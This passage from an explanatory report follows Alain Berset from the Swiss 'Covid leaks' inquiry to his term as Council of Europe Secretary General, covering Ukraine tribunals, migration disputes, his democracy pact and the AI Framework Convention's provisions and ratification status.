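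A special prosecutor, Peter Marti, had come across the evidence by accident while investigating a leak about Crypto, a Swiss encryption machine maker that foreign intelligence services had secretly controlled. He dropped the Crypto case against Lauener, but the evidence pointed to leaks about Covid, and he started to investigate those too.

On 25 January 2023 Berset told the other ministers that he knew of no leaks from his department, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president remains tight-lipped on ‘Covid leaks’* (2023). Parliament's oversight committees had opened an inquiry the day before. Their six-member working group met 14 times and questioned 16 people, including every minister who had served during the period. The committees published the results on 17 November 2023.

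#### What the inquiry established

The Federal Council gave the working group a list of 50 meetings about which it suspected leaks. The group compared the list with coverage in 24 newspapers and found certain or very probable leaks for 38 of them. It traced about 200 articles to leaks. About 50 of these articles described discussions among the ministers or their written objections, which only a few people could have known about.

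The Ringier papers published many of these articles, but Tamedia's *Tages-Anzeiger* and *SonntagsZeitung* published just as many. This counts against the idea that *Blick* got its stories simply through Lauener's contact with Walder. Information about other departments' business also leaked, and the cantons and interest groups had often seen the proposals in advance.

Lauener's emails nevertheless confirmed part of the allegation. He had several times sent Walder press releases, or drafts, before the Federal Council had decided, which the rules forbid. The Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales found no sign that any newspaper had used this information. A member of Berset's staff also emailed Lauener about a list of travel rules, writing "we should leak this". The working group could not link that message to any article either.

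Lauener called his exchanges with Walder normal. He told the inquiry that he had to prepare the public to accept Switzerland's middle course in the pandemic. The committees did not accept this reasoning, even for a crisis.

Berset knew that Lauener and Walder were in regular contact, and he had attended some meetings with Walder on projects such as a vaccination campaign in large companies. He said that he saw Walder as the head of a multinational business, not as a journalist, and that they were not friends. After the report appeared, he told the Tamedia newspapers that "of course" he had known of the contacts and had sometimes been present, as Schlittler (2023) reported in *SonntagsBlick*, a Ringier paper.

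The committees found no proof that Berset knew what the two men told each other, or that he had ordered any leaks. But they found it hard to understand why he had taken no specific action in his department when he knew of both the contacts and the repeated leaks. In his favour, his department filed two criminal complaints over leaks during the pandemic, and no other department filed any.

The leaks also damaged the government's work. Ministers trusted each other less and put fewer objections in writing. They classified more documents as confidential, so fewer experts could comment on them. Some of Berset's colleagues believed the leaks came from his department and helped it by creating public expectations that made his proposals harder to reject. Berset argued that a leak mainly hurts the department in charge, because it adds pressure and makes communication harder.

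#### What it could not establish

The inquiry's evidence had large gaps. The federal administration deletes employees' mailboxes 135 days after they leave, so the working group had Lauener's work emails only up to September 2021. He had also forwarded confidential messages to a private account, but he cancelled it seven weeks after the working group questioned him, and the provider deleted its contents. Walder refused to testify, citing the protection of journalists' sources. The committees did not ask for the files that a court had under seal.

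Berset and Lauener mostly spoke in person, at daily briefings where leaks were a regular topic. The lack of incriminating emails is therefore weak evidence about what Berset knew. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* headed its commentary "Nothing sticks to Monsieur Teflon", according to a press review by Swissinfo. Only the criticism of Berset's management holds up despite these gaps in the evidence, because he confirmed the facts behind it.

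The committees made nine recommendations, including clearer rules for background talks with journalists and longer storage of senior officials' emails. The Federal Council rejected their criticism and said it had already largely implemented the recommendations.

#### How the criminal case ended

In May 2023, the authority that supervises the federal prosecutors accepted Marti's request to give up the case, according to AS-MPC's *Enquête sur des violations du secret de fonction* (2023). The Office of the Attorney General took over. It could not read the most important evidence, seized in searches in May 2022, because Lauener and Walder had demanded that it stay sealed.

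In June 2024 a court in Bern refused to unseal the data, mainly because journalistic sources are protected, according to The Swiss Times' *Analysis of emails from Berset’s head of communications unlawful* (2024). The Attorney General appealed and lost. In early 2025 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that investigators may override this protection only to solve serious crimes or to help someone in immediate danger, as Swissinfo's *Swiss ‘Covid leaks’ scandal* reported.

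A month later, the Attorney General's office announced that it would drop the case against Lauener and Walder because the available evidence did not confirm the suspicions, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss prosecutors to close ‘Covid leaks’ probe*. Both men are therefore presumed innocent. But the prosecutors decided this without seeing the sealed messages, so their decision does not establish what the two men shared.

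### How Berset has described the crisis since

In his farewell to parliament in December 2023, Berset said that even in the hardest moments he had "learnt like never before", according to Swissinfo. He returned to the subject in a lecture on science, politics and the timing of decisions at the University of Fribourg on 14 November 2025. He argued that crises should not be seen only as exceptions, because they can also push institutions to work more intelligently, according to the Council of Europe's *Alain Berset addresses science and policymaking at University of Fribourg* (2025). He also asked whether scientists and politicians can keep working together productively after a crisis. The lecture was part of celebrations at which the university's Faculty of Science and Medicine gave him an honorary doctorate.

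On Bluesky that evening, Berset described Covid as a shock to communication as well as to health. He wrote that in a crisis everything depends on people's ability to build a shared understanding, and that this keeps democracy possible. Lauener had defended his talks with Walder on similar grounds, but ministers had come to trust each other less after reading about their own confidential discussions in the newspapers.

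## How did he become Secretary General, and what has he done in the post?

Ten days after leaving the Swiss government, Berset announced that he wanted to lead the Council of Europe, according to Swissinfo. He had represented Switzerland at the organisation's Reykjavik summit in May 2023, during his second term as Swiss president. The summit was only the fourth since 1949.

### An organisation that works through treaties

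The Council of Europe's member governments draft treaties, and each treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which every member has to accept. People who believe a member state has violated their rights can take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, once they have tried the national courts. The court's judgments are binding, but it cannot enforce them. The Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body in which the member governments sit, is responsible for enforcement and relies mostly on pressure. In 2024 the Swiss parliament rejected a ruling against Switzerland's climate policy.

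The Secretary General runs the staff and the budget and links the Committee of Ministers with the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. The Secretary General cannot vote on treaties and has no authority over the court. Anca Ailincai, a professor of public law at Grenoble, told Swissinfo that the post carries a "power to propose", and that a forceful Secretary General can drive the agenda.

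The Secretary General's one formal tool is Article 52 of the Convention, which allows the office-holder to require a state to explain how its law gives effect to the Convention. Berset's Croatian predecessor, Marija Pejčinović Burić, used it in 2021 after Poland's constitutional court rejected part of the Convention. As a former Swiss president, Berset already had some experience of a post with more prestige than power.

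### The election of 25 June 2024

The Committee of Ministers drew up a shortlist of three, with Berset at the top. The others were Indrek Saar, a Social Democrat and former Estonian culture minister, and Didier Reynders, a Belgian liberal who was then the EU's justice commissioner and had lost the election for the same post in 2019.

Swiss newspapers considered Berset the favourite. He was better known than Saar and younger than Reynders, had twice been president of Switzerland, and had spent months travelling around Europe to meet the people who would vote. But he could have lost if the left and centre had split their votes between the two Social Democrats and let Reynders win, or if French and British members had stayed at home to fight national elections that were only days away.

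No candidate won the absolute majority required in the first round. In the second, where the candidate with the most votes wins, Berset won with 114 of 245 valid ballots (46.5%), ahead of Saar with 85 and Reynders with 46, according to Leblanc's *Former Swiss President Alain Berset elected Secretary General of Council of Europe*. The vote did split between the two Social Democrats, Berset and Saar, as feared, but this didn't help Reynders because they took 199 votes together. The Assembly has 306 seats, so little more than a third of its full membership voted for Berset. His five-year term runs until September 2029.

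### Ukraine

At his first press conference after the vote, Berset promised to keep Ukraine the Council of Europe's priority. The organisation had expelled Russia in March 2022, and its members were already building a legal system to deal with the consequences of the invasion.

The first part is a register of damage, which Berset joined on Switzerland's behalf at Reykjavik on 16 May 2023. The register collects claims for losses caused by the invasion since 24 February 2022, but it does not assess their value or pay them. It now accepts every type of claim, including loss of access to healthcare and education and damage to the environment, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026).

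A claims commission is supposed to take over and set the amounts. More than thirty states and the EU signed a treaty to create it in The Hague in December 2025, but it can start work only after 25 ratifications. The treaty does not settle who will provide the money. Russia is the obvious debtor but has shown no willingness to pay.

The special tribunal is meant to try people for the decision to start the war in Ukraine, rather than to deal with money. The International Criminal Court can prosecute Russians for war crimes committed in Ukraine, but not for starting the war, because Russia never joined the court and could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. In February 2025, an international group working on the new tribunal took what Berset's website called a major step forward in Brussels. On 25 June 2025, Berset and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the agreement to set up the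 tribunal within the Council of Europe.

The tribunal's statute prevents it from trying Russia's president, prime minister or foreign minister while they are in office, though they are the people most responsible for the decision it is meant to judge. The tribunal also needs governments willing to fund and run it. In 2026 Berset still listed its establishment among the efforts to which he was committing the organisation.

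### Migration and the Court of Human Rights

The hardest challenge to Berset has come from the Council's member states. On 22 May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, led by Italy and Denmark, published an open letter about the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that the court had stretched the Convention beyond its original intent and made it too difficult to expel foreigners who commit crimes. They wanted more freedom to decide such cases themselves.

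Berset answered two days later that debate was healthy, but that governments should not politicise the court or put judges under pressure. In June he sounded more flexible, telling *The Times* of London that the system needed to adapt to a changing world and that there were no taboos in discussing how.

The two statements are compatible, because states can amend the Convention or declare how they read it without telling judges how to decide a case. Amendment is slow and in practice needs every member's consent. Berset steered the dispute towards the easier option, a declaration, and invited ministers to Strasbourg in December 2025. At that meeting, 27 of the 46 states called for a narrower reading of two rights that often prevent deportations: protection from inhuman or degrading treatment, and respect for family life. All 46 agreed to prepare a political declaration for the foreign ministers'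 session in Chișinău, Moldova, in May 2026. It was to reaffirm the Convention while recognising that irregular migration and foreign offenders cause real difficulties for governments. Judges can see governments' views in such a declaration but are not bound by it.

The next test came on 16 November 2026, when Austria, Denmark, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands announced plans for a "return hub" in Rwanda. The five countries would send it adults whose asylum claims had failed but who could not return home. These people could then settle in Rwanda or move to another country that would accept them.

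Berset told the Committee of Ministers that return hubs "may help ease pressure on asylum systems" but had to comply with international law, and the Convention in particular, according to the Council of Europe's *Alain Berset calls for "return hubs" to be compatible* (2026). He offered to work with the five governments on this. Euronews' *Council of Europe chief warns against eroding migrant human rights* (2026) reported that he also defended the right of states to tighten their migration policies.

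His condition could be hard to meet. The Convention forbids a state to send people anywhere they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, including the risk that the receiving country will send them on to somewhere dangerous. In 2023 the British Supreme Court stopped an earlier Rwanda scheme for that reason. The new scheme is easier to defend legally, because the British one covered people whose asylum claims nobody had examined. But some people cannot be returned home because they would be in danger there, and for them it matters a great deal whether Rwanda would send them on.

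Many human rights organisations think that setting conditions already concedes too much. On the day of the announcement, 47 groups from 15 countries "firmly reject[ed]" all return hubs outside the EU in the International Rescue Committee's *Joint Statement*. They were criticising the governments' plan, but their objection applies equally to Berset's willingness to help make it lawful. Governments that want fewer obstacles to deportation, meanwhile, have reason to find him too rigid, because he defends the independence of the court whose judgments they dislike. Britain's Conservatives have promised to leave the Convention if they return to power, so no adjustment he could broker would satisfy them.

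Berset has no vote as Secretary General, so he has few alternatives to this middle course. If he rejected the hubs outright, the five governments could ignore him. Offering legal help gives him some influence over the details, but it also makes the scheme look more respectable before anyone knows whether it is lawful.

### The New Democratic Pact for Europe

Berset's main initiative is the New Democratic Pact for Europe, which he proposed in 2025 in response to democratic backsliding. The pact is a programme of work rather than a treaty, and it covers civic education, the protection of elections and public debate, and new ways for citizens to take part in politics.

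Berset argues that military spending alone cannot make Europe safe. "Europe does not have to choose between security and democracy," he wrote in his 2026 annual report, quoted in AgenSIR's *Council of Europe* (2026). He presented the report to the foreign ministers in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe highlights role of democracy and AI governance in security* (2026). In January he had told the ministers' representatives that democracy, the rule of law and human rights "are not weaknesses", according to Agence Europe's *Secretary general of Council of Europe calls for a collective effort* (2026).

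So far the pact has mainly produced a roadmap, consultations and the annual report. Its work on foreign disinformation is the closest to a legal result. A committee of experts is studying whether the Council of Europe could draw up a legal instrument against such disinformation, and a Parliamentary Assembly committee welcomed the study in a draft resolution of May 2026 (PACE, 2026). Governments would still have to decide whether they want such an instrument, then negotiate and ratify it. They would also have to agree on a definition of disinformation that doesn't give a government a new excuse to silence its critics.

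### The treaty on artificial intelligence

The AI Framework Convention is further along, but Berset did not create it. A committee chaired by a Swiss diplomat, Thomas Schneider, negotiated the text, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, 13 days before he took office. His role is to persuade governments to sign and ratify it.

The treaty requires states to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its decommissioning. They must provide for transparency and oversight, give people a way to complain when AI seriously affects their rights, and assess risks. They must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each state can choose its own laws for meeting these requirements.

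| When they signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| On the opening day, before Berset took office | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, European Union |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Montenegro, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

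The number of signatories to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has grown from 10 to 21 during Berset's term. The EU became the first to ratify it, on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, with Berset present (Council of Europe, 2026). It was still the only one to have done so on 23 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

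The treaty enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. For now, the three ratifications have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU.

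Switzerland is one of them, and Berset has said that he looks forward to its ratification. CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Federal Council decided in February 2025 to ratify, but that it must first change Swiss law and planned to start the public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament will then consider the matter, and a referendum may follow.

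### What Berset says about AI

Berset set out his case most fully in a speech in Davos on 20 January 2026, published as *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event* (Berset, 2026). He described harms that were already happening. AI-generated videos had shown Venezuelans celebrating events that never took place, and fake pictures had shown children in Greenland waving American flags. The protests in Iran were real, but people quickly began to doubt the facts about them. He also spoke of software that digitally undresses women and children, automated discrimination, and students who let AI do their thinking.

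He feared a "race to the bottom" in which countries compete by lowering their standards. He answered the charge that rules slow innovation by saying that this treaty focuses on risks rather than predicting or regulating every use of AI, and that each country can apply it in its own way. He compared it with the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which was based on an early recognition that digital technology without rules would undermine trust. In a speech at UN headquarters in New York, Berset said that technology that spreads lies can also be used to detect them.

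This is a reasonable defence of a flexible treaty, but it does not show that rules in general are harmless to innovation. The treaty puts little burden on companies because it leaves the demanding choices to national law. A government that implemented it strictly might well slow down some products, and in the case of undressing software it would intend to.

Berset did not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems in either speech. He came closest at Davos, when he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and warned that "if states do not shape AI, AI will shape states". He looked further ahead in his 2026 article in *TIME*, writing in passages reproduced by the Council of Europe that laws "cannot apply only to the AI we know today", and that a world without agreed rules would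 "hand AI to those who answer to no one". There he was describing the danger of powerful people escaping accountability. The treaty's rules on oversight could also help with loss of control, but their intended purpose is to protect rights.

### Private companies and national security

Critics complained from the start that the treaty lacked means of enforcement and created loopholes, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The only oversight is regular reports by the parties to one another, with no court and no fines.

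The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, which include most developers of AI, a state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise after the United States pushed during the negotiations to leave private companies out. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

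The treaty also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence, two fields where a government's use of AI can do people the most harm.

Supporters of the treaty can reply that states must address the risks from private companies whichever option they choose, and that national security activities must still respect international human rights law. They can add that a stricter text would probably not have attracted the United States. Berset makes a similar point when he calls the treaty "binding, but flexible" and stresses that it suits different legal systems. The reply is stronger for Europe than elsewhere, because the EU's AI Act already binds companies there and people in Council of Europe states can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights. In the United States, the compromise has so far led to a signature but no ratification.

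Berset has also approached companies directly. In October 2026 the Council of Europe and Microsoft signed a framework agreement in Strasbourg to cooperate on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Berset met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for the occasion (Council of Europe, 2026). Such an agreement can bring the organisation expertise and attention, but Microsoft takes part voluntarily, and the treaty's obligations still apply to the company only through the governments that ratify it.
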